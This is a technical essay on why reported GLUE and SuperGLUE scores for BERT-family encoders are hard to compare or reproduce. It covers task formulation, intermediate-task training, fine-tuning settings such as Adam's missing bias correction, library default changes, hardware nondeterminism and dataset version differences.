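RoBERTa scored 89.0 on the WNLI test set, against 65.1 for BERT-large. Its official GLUE score is 8.0 points above BERT-large's 80.5, and WNLI and QNLI together account for 3.3 of those points. Part of that 3.3-point gain must come from the better pretrained model, but RoBERTa was also solving an easier problem on both tasks.

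The best WSC score on the SuperGLUE leaderboard jumped from 64 to 89 percent when RoBERTa appeared. In *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) measured how much the formulation matters by comparing six formulations, from the SuperGLUE baseline's to RoBERTa's. They ran each one 60 times with randomly chosen settings and seeds. The table shows their results for RoBERTa-large. Each test score comes from an ensemble of the five best models.

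| Formulation | How the model decides | Test accuracy | Standard deviation of validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-Span (SuperGLUE baseline) | Compares the vectors of the pronoun and the noun phrase, and answers yes or no | 80 | 4 |
| P-Sent | Puts the noun phrase in place of the pronoun and judges that sentence alone | 67 | 5 |
| MC-Sent-NoPairLoss | Trains like P-Sent, but answers yes only if the phrase beats the other candidates | 86 | 6 |
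| MC-Sent-NoSoftmax | Also trains on the other candidates, judging each separately | 77 | 8 |
| MC-Sent | Trains on all the candidates with a softmax across them | 77 | 7 |
| MC-MLM (RoBERTa) | Hides the pronoun and uses the pretrained word-prediction layer to score the candidates | 86 | 2 |

Switching from the baseline's formulation to RoBERTa's, with the same pretrained weights, raised validation accuracy by 21.1 points for RoBERTa-large and 10.5 points for BERT-large.

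The test results are less clear. The same change of formulation raised the test score by only 6 points, and three of the four intermediate versions did worse than the baseline. With 146 test items, a score near 80 has a standard error of about 3 points, so some of this is noise. The cleanest comparison is between P-Sent and MC-Sent-NoPairLoss, because only the decision rule changes. The gain from that change is 19 points in the paper's table but 6 in its text.

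The estimated share of the jump from 64 to 89 that came from the reformulation therefore differs between the test and validation sets. RoBERTa-large reached 80 on the test set with the old formulation, which suggests that the better model and the search over 60 runs explain more of the jump than the reformulation does, but the validation results suggest the opposite. Liu, Huang and colleagues saw no obvious sign of similar effects in RoBERTa's results on other tasks, so the Winograd tasks are probably an extreme case.

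### Training on other tasks first

Starting from an MNLI model is an example of intermediate-task training. The researcher fine-tunes the pretrained model on MNLI, replaces the output layer (MNLI has three labels and RTE has two), and fine-tunes again on the small task. MNLI and RTE both involve deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and MNLI has almost 160 times as many training examples, so the model has already had a lot of relevant training before it is fine-tuned on RTE.

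Multi-task training mixes the tasks instead of training on them in sequence. *Massive Multi-Task Learning with Snorkel MeTaL*, from the Stanford DAWN research group, describes an entry that set a new GLUE record in 2019. The group kept BERT's design and added only training signal. All the tasks shared one copy of BERT, and each had its own small output layer. The group trained the model for ten epochs on shuffled batches from the different tasks, then fine-tuned the best checkpoint on each task separately for five more. It reported the effect of each step on RTE.

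| Step | RTE validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning of BERT | 76.5 |
| Training on several tasks together | 82.3 |
| Further fine-tuning on RTE alone | 83.4 |
| Extra output layers for two difficult kinds of example | 84.1 |

The difficult examples were those with rare punctuation or several pronouns. Accuracy on the examples with several pronouns rose from 58.3 to 75.0. An ensemble of six models then added about one point on the test set.

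The steps in the table raised the same pretrained model's score by 7.6 points, or 21 sentence pairs. The true benefit may be somewhat smaller, since Stanford DAWN noticed overfitting to the small validation set. To counter this, it trained the ensemble members on different splits of the data. RTE was also one of the tasks that gained most from extra training. CoLA, which has little in common with the other tasks, did best when trained alone.

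Later entries used more elaborate methods. *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* describes the fine-tuning of Vega v2, the six-billion-parameter model that led SuperGLUE in October 2022. For CB, COPA and WSC, which have at most 554 training examples each, the team used prompt-tuning, which keeps the model's weights fixed and trains only a short series of vectors placed before the input. The team first trained a prompt on a related task and used the model with that prompt as a teacher. They then trained a new prompt on both the teacher's predictions and the correct labels. They used a measure of similarity between prompts to choose the related task and to decide how much weight to give the teacher. RTE, for example, was a good source task for COPA.

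On the other five tasks, the team updated all the weights and used two further techniques. Adversarial fine-tuning slightly disturbs the word vectors during training so that the model learns to give stable answers. In transductive fine-tuning, a fine-tuned model labels data, trains on those labels along with the original ones, and repeats the cycle. The team meant this to narrow the gap between training and test data, but didn't specify which texts the model labelled. Anyone trying to repeat the work would need to know, because transductive methods often use the test inputs, which SuperGLUE's rules forbid.

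Vega v2 finished 0.1 points ahead of the runner-up, Google's ST-MoE-32B. It scored lower on BoolQ, MultiRC, ReCoRD and WiC, but higher on CB, COPA, RTE and WSC. Its lead on WSC was 98.6 to 96.6, a difference of three of the 146 test items. The team credited its pretraining method and prompt transfer, but published no SuperGLUE score for Vega v2 with ordinary fine-tuning, so readers can't tell how much each contributed.

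### How recent encoder papers report GLUE

Papers on new encoders now mostly report development scores from single models rather than ensembles. They generally leave out WNLI, but many still start from a model fine-tuned on MNLI. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) introduced ModernBERT, the best-known recent encoder. *NeoBERT* (2025) introduced a 250-million-parameter model, and *Seq vs Seq* (2025) introduced the Ettin family. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, October 2026) reported a GLUE average of 91.0.

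| Model | Scores | MNLI start | Search on each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018) | Test | None | 4 learning rates |
| RoBERTa (2019), single models | Development | None | 6 settings, compared by the median of 5 seeds |
| ModernBERT (2024) | Development | RTE, MRPC, STS-B | 48 settings |
| NeoBERT (2025) | Development | RTE, MRPC, STS-B, QNLI | 40 or 60 settings |
| Ettin (2025) | As ModernBERT | As ModernBERT | As ModernBERT |
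| UltraBERT (2026) | Development | RTE, MRPC, STS-B | Best setting for each seed, then the median of 4 seeds on small tasks |

NeoBERT has two figures because its appendix text describes a grid of 40 settings, while a table caption gives 60. The final model's best settings include a batch size of 2 and a learning rate of 0.000008, which occur only in the larger grid, so 60 is probably right for that model.

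Searching over many fine-tuning runs is practical on small tasks. *SqueezeBERT* (2020), a paper on a faster encoder, reports that one fine-tuning run took 15 minutes on RTE and 14 hours on MNLI. At that speed, 60 runs take 15 hours on RTE and five weeks on MNLI. A larger search is also more likely to produce a high development score by chance.

Reporting practices vary. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) used a smaller search of 18 settings and reported only the best one for each model. *Prototype Transformer* (2026), a paper on a new language-model design, reports test scores in the main text and development scores in the appendix. It used the development set to choose a checkpoint before producing the test predictions.

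The larger problem is that these papers usually copy older models' scores from earlier publications, which followed other protocols. ModernBERT-base averages 88.4 on GLUE and RoBERTa-base 86.4. Just over half of that difference comes from RTE, where they score 87.4 and 78.7. But ModernBERT had already been fine-tuned on MNLI before it was fine-tuned on RTE, whereas the RoBERTa score comes from fine-tuning the plain pretrained model. A fair comparison would start both models the same way, and ModernBERT's lead would probably shrink.

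NeoBERT is smaller than RoBERTa-large but has about the same average score, 89.0 compared with 88.9. It scores higher on only two of the eight tasks, RTE and MRPC, and for both it was fine-tuned from a model already trained on MNLI. The MRPC metrics also differ, since NeoBERT's score is the average of accuracy and F1, while RoBERTa-large's is accuracy alone.

Even the scores of BERT-large vary from table to table.

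| Paper with the table | RTE | CoLA | QQP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NeoBERT* | 70.1 | 60.5 | 72.1 | 82.1 |
| *RoBERTa* | 70.4 | 60.6 | 91.3 | 84.1 (calculated from eight tasks) |
| *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* | 83.8 | 56.2 | 90.9 | 85.2 |

The caption of the NeoBERT table says the scores are development scores, but the BERT row has the test scores from the original BERT paper, with F1 for QQP. NeoBERT scores 90.7 on QQP, so it seems to beat BERT-large by almost 19 points on a task where the real difference is close to zero.

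BERT-large has an RTE score of 83.8 in the ModernBERT table and 70.4 in the RoBERTa table, a difference of 37 sentence pairs. The ModernBERT team took the higher score from the paper on MosaicBERT, another variant of BERT. *Expanding Expressivity in Transformer Models with MöbiusAttention* (2024) followed the MosaicBERT procedure and describes it as starting RTE, MRPC and STS-B from a model already fine-tuned on MNLI. This probably explains most of the difference, though other settings may also have changed. Someone who fine-tunes BERT-large on RTE in the ordinary way and gets 70 has reproduced the score in the RoBERTa table but is 14 points below the one in the ModernBERT table.

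The newest papers still copy scores from other papers. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) lists such scores next to its own GLUE average of 86.0, from a model with only 31 million parameters, and states the MRPC metric for its own models but not for the others. Reusing a complete evaluation protocol works better. The Ettin team used ModernBERT's set-up, so the average of 88.9 for its base model is comparable with ModernBERT's 88.4. Park and colleagues reran the Ettin models and came within 0.2 points of the reported GLUE averages.

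### Should a leaderboard reward the best system?

Leaderboard teams can reasonably defend their methods. A leaderboard is meant to show how well anyone can do the tasks, and a company that needs an accurate classifier has no reason to refuse an ensemble or a better starting point. The Vega v2 team argues that most high-ranking entries bring "new insights and better practices". One example that supports this is starting from a model fine-tuned on MNLI, which RoBERTa's leaderboard entry did in 2019 and which is now an ordinary step in papers on encoders. Stanford DAWN was also open about the source of its gains, and chose a plain BERT model to show what extra supervision could do.

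Critics reply that the score is usually reported under the pretrained model's name, so readers credit that model with the whole result. Liu, Huang and colleagues observed that many papers attributed the rise in WSC scores to better pretraining and additional data, while nobody had seriously studied how the task was formulated. They argued that using spaCy to find candidate phrases raised scores greatly without much changing the model's ability to reason, and they asked benchmark designers either to supply the candidates or to forbid their use. The term "pretrained model" adds to the confusion. In *Get more for less* (2024), a paper on choosing training data, the "pretrained model" for RTE and MRPC is a BERT already fine-tuned on MNLI.

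The defence justifies the entries, but not using their scores to compare pretrained models. That comparison requires the surrounding steps to be the same, or at least equally favourable to each model. Identical settings can be unfair, because some models need different learning rates. The ModernBERT team ran its own hyperparameter search on a rival encoder, GTE-en-MLM, and got inconsistent results, so it used GTE-en-MLM's published scores to avoid understating that model's ability.

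A simple remedy is to report the plain and improved results separately, as the RoBERTa team did. In *MoLEx*, Teo and Nguyen (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa with LoRA from the plain pretrained weights and again from an MNLI model, and put the results in separate parts of the table. For the plain experiment on RTE with RoBERTa-base, the score to reproduce is 76.9, with a spread of 1.1 points over five seeds.

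## Fine-tuning scripts and settings that papers leave out

A fine-tuning script has a dozen or so settings, but many papers list only the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. Two people can therefore use the same pretrained weights, task and reporting rule and still run different experiments. Most of the missing settings change a score by a few tenths of a point, but a few determine whether the model learns the task at all.

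### What a script decides

The table lists the main settings and some of the values in use. Most of the values come from two studies of why fine-tuning fails: *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) and *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020).

| Setting | What it controls | Values in use |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer variant | How gradients turn into changes in the weights | Adam without bias correction (original BERT code), Adam with it (PyTorch) |
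| Adam's β₂ | How slowly Adam forgets old gradients | 0.999 for BERT, 0.98 for RoBERTa |
| Warm-up | How long the learning rate takes to reach its peak | 10% of updates for BERT, 6% for RoBERTa, 25% for XLNet on RTE |
| Schedule | What the learning rate does after the peak | Linear fall to zero, or no change |
| Training length | Number of updates | 3 epochs for BERT, 10 for ELECTRA on RTE |
| Effective batch size | Number of examples behind each update | 16 or 32 for BERT |
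| Maximum length | Where the program cuts off a long text | 512 tokens in the fairseq command for RoBERTa |
| Dropout | Share of internal values set to zero at random during training | 0.1 for BERT, none for ALBERT |
| Weight decay | How strongly training pulls the weights towards zero | 0.01 for BERT, 0.1 for RoBERTa |
| Gradient clipping | Upper limit on the size of the gradient | 1.0 for BERT, none for RoBERTa |
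| Checkpoint rule | Which saved weights get the final score | The last, or the best on the development set |
| Numerical precision | How many bits store each number | 32, or a mixture of 16 and 32 |
| Library version | The default for everything the user doesn't set | Changes with each release |

The effective batch size depends on the machine as well as the command. In Hugging Face's Trainer, it is the batch size per device, times the number of batches accumulated before each update, times the number of devices. With a batch size of 32 per device, three epochs of RTE take 234 updates on one GPU. On four GPUs, the same command has an effective batch size of 128 and takes about 60 updates. With a warm-up of 100 updates, the four-GPU run would end before the learning rate reached its peak.

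Even a complete command can be ambiguous. A comment in *Finetuning RoBERTa on GLUE tasks* describes the RTE run as ten epochs with a batch size of 16 and gives its length as 2,036 updates, but ten epochs over 2,490 examples take only about 1,560. (For the other seven tasks, the listed number of updates is within 2 percent of what the size of the data implies.) The command stops training after ten epochs, but its schedule lowers the learning rate as if the run would continue to update 2,036, so the rate is still about a quarter of its peak when training ends. A limit of 4,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) per batch might add some updates, but only where a batch contains an example longer than 275 tokens.

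Someone who reads "ten epochs" and writes a new script will normally let the learning rate fall to zero over those ten epochs. Zhang and colleagues instead list the length of RoBERTa's RTE run as 2,036 updates, which is about 13 epochs. Both are reasonable readings of the instructions.

The fairseq command also keeps the checkpoint with the highest development accuracy on every task except STS-B, where it keeps the one with the lowest loss. CoLA's official metric is Matthews correlation, so the checkpoint it keeps for that task may not have the best score.

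### The missing step in BERT's optimizer

The best-documented omission concerns Adam, the optimizer that most people use to fine-tune BERT. An optimizer works from gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient *g* and another of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

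The usual values of β₁ and β₂ are 0.9 and 0.999. Both averages start at zero and take in new gradients slowly, so they are much too small during the first updates. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, who designed Adam, included a bias correction that scales them up:

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t} \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

With learning rate α and a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero, the corrected update of a weight θ is

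$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

Devlin and colleagues left out the correction in the code for BERT. Their version, BertAdam, uses the raw averages:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the first gradient is 1. Then *m* is 0.1 and *v* is 0.001, so BertAdam changes the weight by about 3.2 times the learning rate (0.1/√0.001 ≈ 3.2). With bias correction, *m* and *v* both become 1, and the weight changes by the learning rate.

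Leaving ε aside, the ratio of the uncorrected step to the corrected one depends only on the number of the update:

$$R(t) = \frac{1-\beta_1^t}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}$$

| Update | Ratio with β₂ = 0.999 (BERT) | Ratio with β₂ = 0.98 (RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 23 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 234 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

With BERT's settings, the ratio first rises because the running average of the gradient approaches its steady value much sooner than the running average of the squared gradient. The ratio peaks at about 6.6 on update 12 and then falls slowly. In a 234-update run on RTE, every step is therefore at least twice as large as expected from the learning rate.

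Warm-up doesn't protect such a short run. It takes up 10 percent of the 234 updates, so the learning rate peaks after 23, when the uncorrected step is still six times the corrected one. On MNLI, warm-up lasts almost 3,700 updates, and by the end of it the difference is only about 1 percent. This explains why an error in the optimizer could go unnoticed on the large tasks.

Other programmers copied the omission. Zhang and colleagues found it in Hugging Face's Transformers, AllenNLP, GluonNLP, MT-DNN, FARM and *jiant*. They also list the SuperGLUE paper among the studies that used this version of Adam. "We used Adam" in a paper from those years could therefore refer to either algorithm.

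### How often runs fail without the correction

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large with 50 seeds on each of four small tasks, once with BertAdam and once with corrected Adam. All runs used a learning rate of 0.00002, a batch size of 32 and three epochs. With BertAdam, 48 percent of the RTE runs scored below 55 percent, close to the 52 or 53 percent from always predicting the most common answer. Scores varied much less with corrected Adam on all four tasks.

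A further experiment with the correction and 20 seeds gave a mean of 69.5 on RTE, with a standard deviation of 2.5. A single failed run would have raised the standard deviation to nearly 4, so probably none failed. The scores come from half of the RTE development set because the team used the other half to choose checkpoints.

A single run of BERT-large's original fine-tuning recipe on RTE had almost an even chance of scoring about 15 to 20 points below the reported 70.1. Devlin and colleagues avoided such scores by keeping the best of several runs.

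Mosbach and colleagues got even worse results with what they describe as the default recipe. They used the same learning rate and number of epochs, also without the correction, but a batch size of 16. They compared this with their own recipe, which adds the correction and trains for 20 epochs. The table gives development scores over 25 seeds.

| Task | Default: mean | Default: standard deviation | Default: best run | New recipe: mean | New recipe: standard deviation | New recipe: best run |
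|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (accuracy) | 50.9 | 4.5 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 2.7 | 71.1 |
| MRPC (F1) | 84.0 | 3.9 | 91.2 | 90.3 | 0.8 | 91.7 |
| CoLA (Matthews correlation) | 45.6 | 25.6 | 64.6 | 62.1 | 1.8 | 65.3 |

The default runs' mean of 50.9 on RTE is below the score for always giving the most common answer, so nearly all of them must have failed. The CoLA figures are consistent with a quarter of the runs scoring 0 and the rest scoring about 61. On MRPC and CoLA, however, the best runs score nearly the same with both recipes, so a paper that reported only its best run could use either recipe and get a similar score.

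The failure rates on RTE also differ between the two studies, even though both used a version of the standard BERT recipe. Batch size is one possible reason. Another is that Zhang and colleagues evaluated each run ten times and kept the best checkpoint, whereas Mosbach and colleagues judged failure by accuracy at the end of training.

### What happens in a failed run

In a failed run, the model stops learning almost at once. Mosbach and colleagues found that the training loss on RTE stayed close to 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which is the loss of a model that gives each of two labels a probability of one half. The problem therefore differs from overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones.

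They traced the failure to vanishing gradients. BERT-large has 24 layers, and the training signal has to pass from the output layer down through all of them. In the failed run they examined, the gradients were large only in the top layers and close to zero in the lower ones. In a successful run, the lower gradients were also small at first, but began to grow after about 70 updates and ended nearly a hundred times as large as in the failed run.

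An older explanation for failed fine-tuning runs was catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses its pretrained abilities while learning a new task. Mosbach and colleagues tested it by putting the pretrained weights back into a failed model, one layer at a time from the top. Restoring about ten of the 24 layers was often enough to recover the model's ability to predict hidden words, so the damage was confined to the upper layers. The failed models hadn't learned RTE either, which makes forgetting look like a result of the failure. In failed runs, the top layers keep receiving large updates while the rest of the network barely changes.

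Researchers had also blamed small datasets for failed runs. To test this, Mosbach and colleagues cut the training sets of CoLA, MRPC and QNLI to 1,000 examples each. With the usual three epochs, many more runs failed than on the full data. They then trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many updates as a full-data run. No run failed on MRPC or QNLI, and only one of 25 failed on CoLA, though the models still scored lower than those trained on all the data. The number of updates evidently matters more for stability than the number of examples.

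Longer training in this experiment also meant a longer warm-up, because the warm-up was always 10 percent of the run. Three epochs over 1,000 examples at a batch size of 16 take 189 updates, so the learning rate peaks around update 19. At that point, the missing correction makes each step 6.3 times as large as it should be. A run as long as full QNLI training has almost 20,000 updates and reaches its peak rate near update 1,960, where the step is only 8 percent too large. The longer runs may have succeeded mainly because their early updates were smaller.

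*Simplifying Adam* (Laing and Orvieto, 2025), a study of pretraining, supports this reading. Laing and Orvieto trained a 160-million-parameter language model with and without bias correction, at a range of learning rates. The correction made no difference to the final result with a warm-up and the best learning rate, but leaving it out made the result worse with a constant learning rate and the usual β values. They conclude that the correction is only a clumsy form of warm-up and recommend removing it. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025), also a study of pretraining, found that the difference the correction makes vanishes as training goes on.

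These results are consistent with the experiments on BERT. The effect of omitting Adam's bias correction fades over a long pretraining run, but fine-tuning on RTE ends before it has disappeared. A researcher who tunes the learning rate can choose a lower one to offset the oversized steps, but people who repeat a published experiment generally copy its rate. Without the correction, a rate of 0.00002 produces early steps as large as a rate of 0.0001 or more would produce with it. Mosbach and colleagues found that the correction makes higher learning rates usable, and that training longer at a low rate also gives stable results.

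### RoBERTa and other causes of failure

RoBERTa was less sensitive to the missing correction than BERT or ALBERT in experiments by Mosbach and colleagues. A likely reason is its lower β₂ of 0.98, which keeps the uncorrected step to at most about 1.6 times the corrected one. The excess is nearly gone after 100 updates. Zhou and colleagues presumably used Hugging Face's default of 0.999 for RoBERTa, since they list no other value.

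The correction doesn't prevent every failure. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on RTE with corrected Adam, using fairseq's learning rate, batch size and warm-up. Their scores averaged 78.2 across seeds, with a standard deviation of 12.1. Three or four failures among twenty runs, with the others at about 84, would produce roughly these figures. Copying fairseq's main settings may therefore not eliminate the failed RTE runs in Zhou and colleagues' study. Zhang and colleagues' settings table omits β₂, so it isn't clear whether their optimizer settings matched fairseq's.

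The pretrained weights may cause part of the trouble. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the top few layers with fresh random weights before fine-tuning, RoBERTa's mean on RTE rose to 83.5 and the standard deviation fell to 1.4. BERT-large improved from 69.5 to 72.6. They argue that the top layers are too specialised in predicting hidden words to be a good starting point for another task. But ELECTRA was very unstable on CoLA with or without the fresh layers, with standard deviations of about 20 points.

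### A learning rate of 0.0003 or 0.0002

A seemingly small error in the learning rate can also make a run fail. Sean scored 0 on CoLA with the released scripts for LoRA, not full fine-tuning. He stopped getting a constant correlation of 0 after changing the learning rate from the script's 0.0003 to the paper's 0.0002. A reply in the same thread gives a CoLA score of 63.48 and describes it as matching the paper.

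A Matthews correlation of exactly 0 usually means the model gives every sentence the same label. Here a learning rate 1.5 times too high was enough to cause that. BertAdam and corrected Adam differ much more during the first hundred updates, although full fine-tuning uses learning rates about ten times lower than these.

Changing the learning rate didn't help on MNLI, where Sean had scored 31.3, and the person who matched CoLA couldn't match any other task. BERT normally trains without trouble on a dataset as large as MNLI, so a score at the level of guessing suggests a different fault. The learning rate was the easy mismatch to spot because both the script and the paper stated it.

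### Defaults that change with the library

On 11 July 2019, Hugging Face changed its default optimizer from BertAdam to bias-corrected Adam. Two people who installed the current code a few days apart could therefore have run the same training command with different optimizers, and the one using BertAdam would have faced a high risk of failure on RTE. Readers can't tell which optimizer was used if a paper cites the library without its version, or at least a date.

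The new optimizer, AdamW, has a switch for the correction, and it is on by default. According to a note in Hugging Face's *Source code for pytorch_transformers.optimization*, turning it off gives the behaviour of the original BERT code. Someone repeating a result from before the change has to know to turn it off, even though this makes the recipe worse.

BertAdam had also handled the learning-rate schedule and gradient clipping. According to Hugging Face's *Migrating from previous packages*, both became separate steps that the user's script has to include. A programmer who changed only the optimizer's name would have lost both without seeing an error. The guide also warns that models now load in evaluation mode. A hand-written training loop has to switch the model to training mode, or it will fine-tune without dropout.

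A GitHub issue reposted as *huggingface transformers two bugs in adamw* attributes one more difference to the July 2019 change. The new code adds ε before correcting the second-moment average for bias, whereas the standard formula adds it afterwards. This makes ε effectively about 32 times as large on the first update. The difference matters only for weights whose gradients are close to ε, which defaults to 0.000001, so it is unlikely to explain a large gap in scores.

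Optimizers with the same name can also differ between libraries. A forum post, *AdamW Pytorch vs Huggingface*, notes that the default weight decay was 0 in Hugging Face's AdamW and 0.01 in PyTorch's. Switching a script from one to the other without setting the weight decay would have silently changed it.

Version 5 of Transformers, released in January 2026, changed more defaults. Earlier versions converted a model's weights to 32-bit numbers on loading unless the user specified otherwise. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5 release notes* state that a model now keeps the precision it was saved in. This makes no difference to a model saved in 32 bits, but it can cause serious problems for one saved in the 16-bit format bfloat16. Near 0.05, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00024 apart, so if an update changes a weight of that size by 0.00002, the result rounds back to the old value.

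The same release removed the options for setting the warm-up as a ratio and the batch size per GPU. Those changes are less dangerous because anyone running an old command that uses these options will notice that it needs rewriting. Hugging Face also planned to publish a minor version every week instead of every five weeks, so recording the exact version number has become more important.

### Omissions that cost tenths of a point

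The settings that cause failures mostly affect the size of the first few hundred updates. They include the optimizer variant, learning rate and warm-up, as well as the batch size and number of epochs, which affect the updates through the schedule. Once a run gets through these updates without failing, other differences tend to matter much less.

Numerical precision is one such setting. Mixed-precision training does some of the arithmetic in 16 bits to save time. Zhang and colleagues compared it with full 32-bit training over 20 runs on each of four small tasks. On MRPC, the mean score was 89.2 with mixed precision and 88.7 without. The differences were not statistically significant on any of the four tasks. This doesn't show that using bfloat16 in the case above was harmless, since mixed precision normally keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights for the updates.

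Even bias correction has little effect when the dataset is large. On MNLI, Zhang and colleagues measured a development accuracy of 86.0 without it and 85.9 with it, averaged over three runs.

Weight decay can hardly matter in such short training. At each update, AdamW shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay. With BERT's peak rate of 0.00002 and a decay of 0.01, a whole RTE run of 234 updates shrinks the weights by about 0.002 percent. RoBERTa's decay is ten times as strong and its run is much longer, but the total is still about 0.2 percent. Unsurprisingly, Zhang and colleagues saw no noticeable benefit from weight decay.

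Training length is harder to classify. With the correction in place, Zhang and colleagues compared three epochs of training with longer runs, for which they chose the number of updates separately for each task.

| Task | Three epochs | Longer training |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 69.5 | 72.3 |
| MRPC | 90.8 | 90.5 |
| STS-B | 89.0 | 89.6 |
| CoLA | 63.0 | 62.4 |
| MNLI, with 1,000 training examples | 52.2 | 67.5 |

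On three of the four complete datasets, the choice of training length changed the mean by 0.6 points or less. On the reduced MNLI, three epochs amounted to only 96 updates, and training longer added 15 points. A default of three epochs can therefore be harmless on one dataset and the main reason for a bad score on another.

The rule for choosing which checkpoint to score can add a few points on a small task. Mosbach and colleagues trained BERT on RTE for 20 epochs and found that development accuracy still fluctuated considerably after the training loss was close to zero. Models with nearly the same loss also had noticeably different accuracies. Scoring the best checkpoint instead of the last one takes advantage of these fluctuations.

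The training log usually shows whether a low score comes from a failed run. If the loss on a two-label task like RTE stays at 0.69, the run has failed, and the first things to check are the optimizer, the learning rate and the warm-up. If the loss falls normally but the score is a point below the reported one, changing those settings may not help, and the difference may come from the rule for choosing a checkpoint or from chance.

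### The same seed on another machine

Fixing the seed doesn't always make a run repeatable, because computers round the results of arithmetic, and rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. In 32-bit floating point, adding 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −100,000,000 and 1 first gives −100,000,000, since the format can't represent −99,999,999, and the total is 0. A GPU splits a long sum among many parallel threads, and the last digits of the result can change if the threads finish in a different order. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) examines this effect and PyTorch's options for forcing a fixed order.

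Training can magnify tiny differences. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained two networks that were identical except for one weight in the first layer, which differed by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. The trained networks differed about as much as networks given different random starting weights or a different order of examples.

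Scores can change between runs even when the code, settings and seeds stay the same. *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (November 2026) reports two such sets of runs for graph networks, which classify the items in a network of links. One set used an NVIDIA GPU and PyTorch 2.11, and the other used a laptop processor and PyTorch 2.14. With one type of model, a run and its repeat differed by 0.59 to 0.89 points on average, about half as much as two runs with different seeds would. The largest difference for a single seed was 3.8 points. With a second type of model on the same data, the average difference was 1.88 points and the largest was 7.5.

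Averaging over ten seeds reduced the differences, but the two machines' means still differed by up to 0.94 points with the first type of model and 1.73 with the second. The machines also ran different PyTorch versions, which may have produced different starting weights from the same seed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the hardware from that of the PyTorch version. Someone rerunning an old GLUE experiment usually changes both too.

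Earlier experiments found effects of a similar size. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) cites experiments by Pham and colleagues in which hardware and software alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9 percent and accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4 percent. The effects of different sources of randomness don't simply add up. A second source may add little variation to the first, and removing only one may not make the results any steadier.

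None of these figures comes from fine-tuning a language model, where the effects are probably smaller when training goes normally. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a network, slightly changed the weights of one, and trained both on the same sequence of examples. Networks with random starting weights drifted apart even when just one weight had been changed. Pretrained networks, including BERT, were far more stable, and a longer warm-up increased stability further. But stability varied greatly between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes reduced it. Kwok and colleagues mainly compared the networks' weights and internal representations, so their results don't directly show how much GLUE scores would change.

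The risk is greatest with a recipe that fails about half the time, like the uncorrected one on RTE. A rounding difference in the first updates could determine whether a given seed succeeds, so seed 42 might score 70 on one machine and 53 on another.

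## Differences in data versions, splits and metrics

Two people can fine-tune the same model in the same way and still report different scores for "QNLI" or "GLUE average". The organisers replaced some of the data, researchers sometimes split it in their own way, and several tasks have two official metrics. Running more seeds doesn't remove these differences.

### The two versions of QNLI

The GLUE organisers replaced the QNLI data in early 2019. The first version expired on 30 January, according to *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019). Wang and colleagues explain in a footnote to the final GLUE paper that this version had a flaw that let people solve an easier task instead.

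Devlin and colleagues first posted *BERT* in October 2018 and revised it in May 2019. The QNLI test scores differ between the two editions.

| Model | QNLI, October 2018 | QNLI, May 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 91.1 | 92.7 |
| BERT-base | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| OpenAI GPT | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| BiLSTM with ELMo and attention | 79.9 | 79.8 |

Only the QNLI scores in the table changed. The paper doesn't explain why, but the new data is the obvious reason. BERT-large's lead over GPT, OpenAI's earlier model, grew from 3.0 to 5.3 points. BERT's scores rose while GPT's fell, so no fixed correction can convert old QNLI scores into new ones.

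The revised BERT paper probably mixes the two versions of the QNLI data. In its table of pretraining ablations, BERT-base has the same QNLI development score, 88.4, in both editions of the paper, so that score probably comes from the old data.

The dataset size listed in a paper does not reliably identify the version either. Wang and colleagues list 108,000 training examples, while the current release has 104,743. But *DeBERTaV3* (2021), published almost three years after the change, also lists 108,000. *DeBERTaV3* may have copied the old figure.

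### Downloading QQP and MRPC

TensorFlow's dataset catalogue changed its source for QQP in version 2.0.0 of its GLUE package. The release note doesn't describe how the data differs. Version 2.0.0 is now the default, so an old script that doesn't specify a version may now load different data. The effect on scores is probably small, because the answers to about 40 of QQP's 40,430 development examples would have to change to move accuracy by 0.1 points.

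MRPC is more troublesome because the organisers can't host it for legal reasons. In *Script for downloading data of the GLUE benchmark*, the GitHub user W4ngatang directs people to Microsoft's original files or to a copy in which the text is already split into words and punctuation marks. Both have training and test files but no development set.

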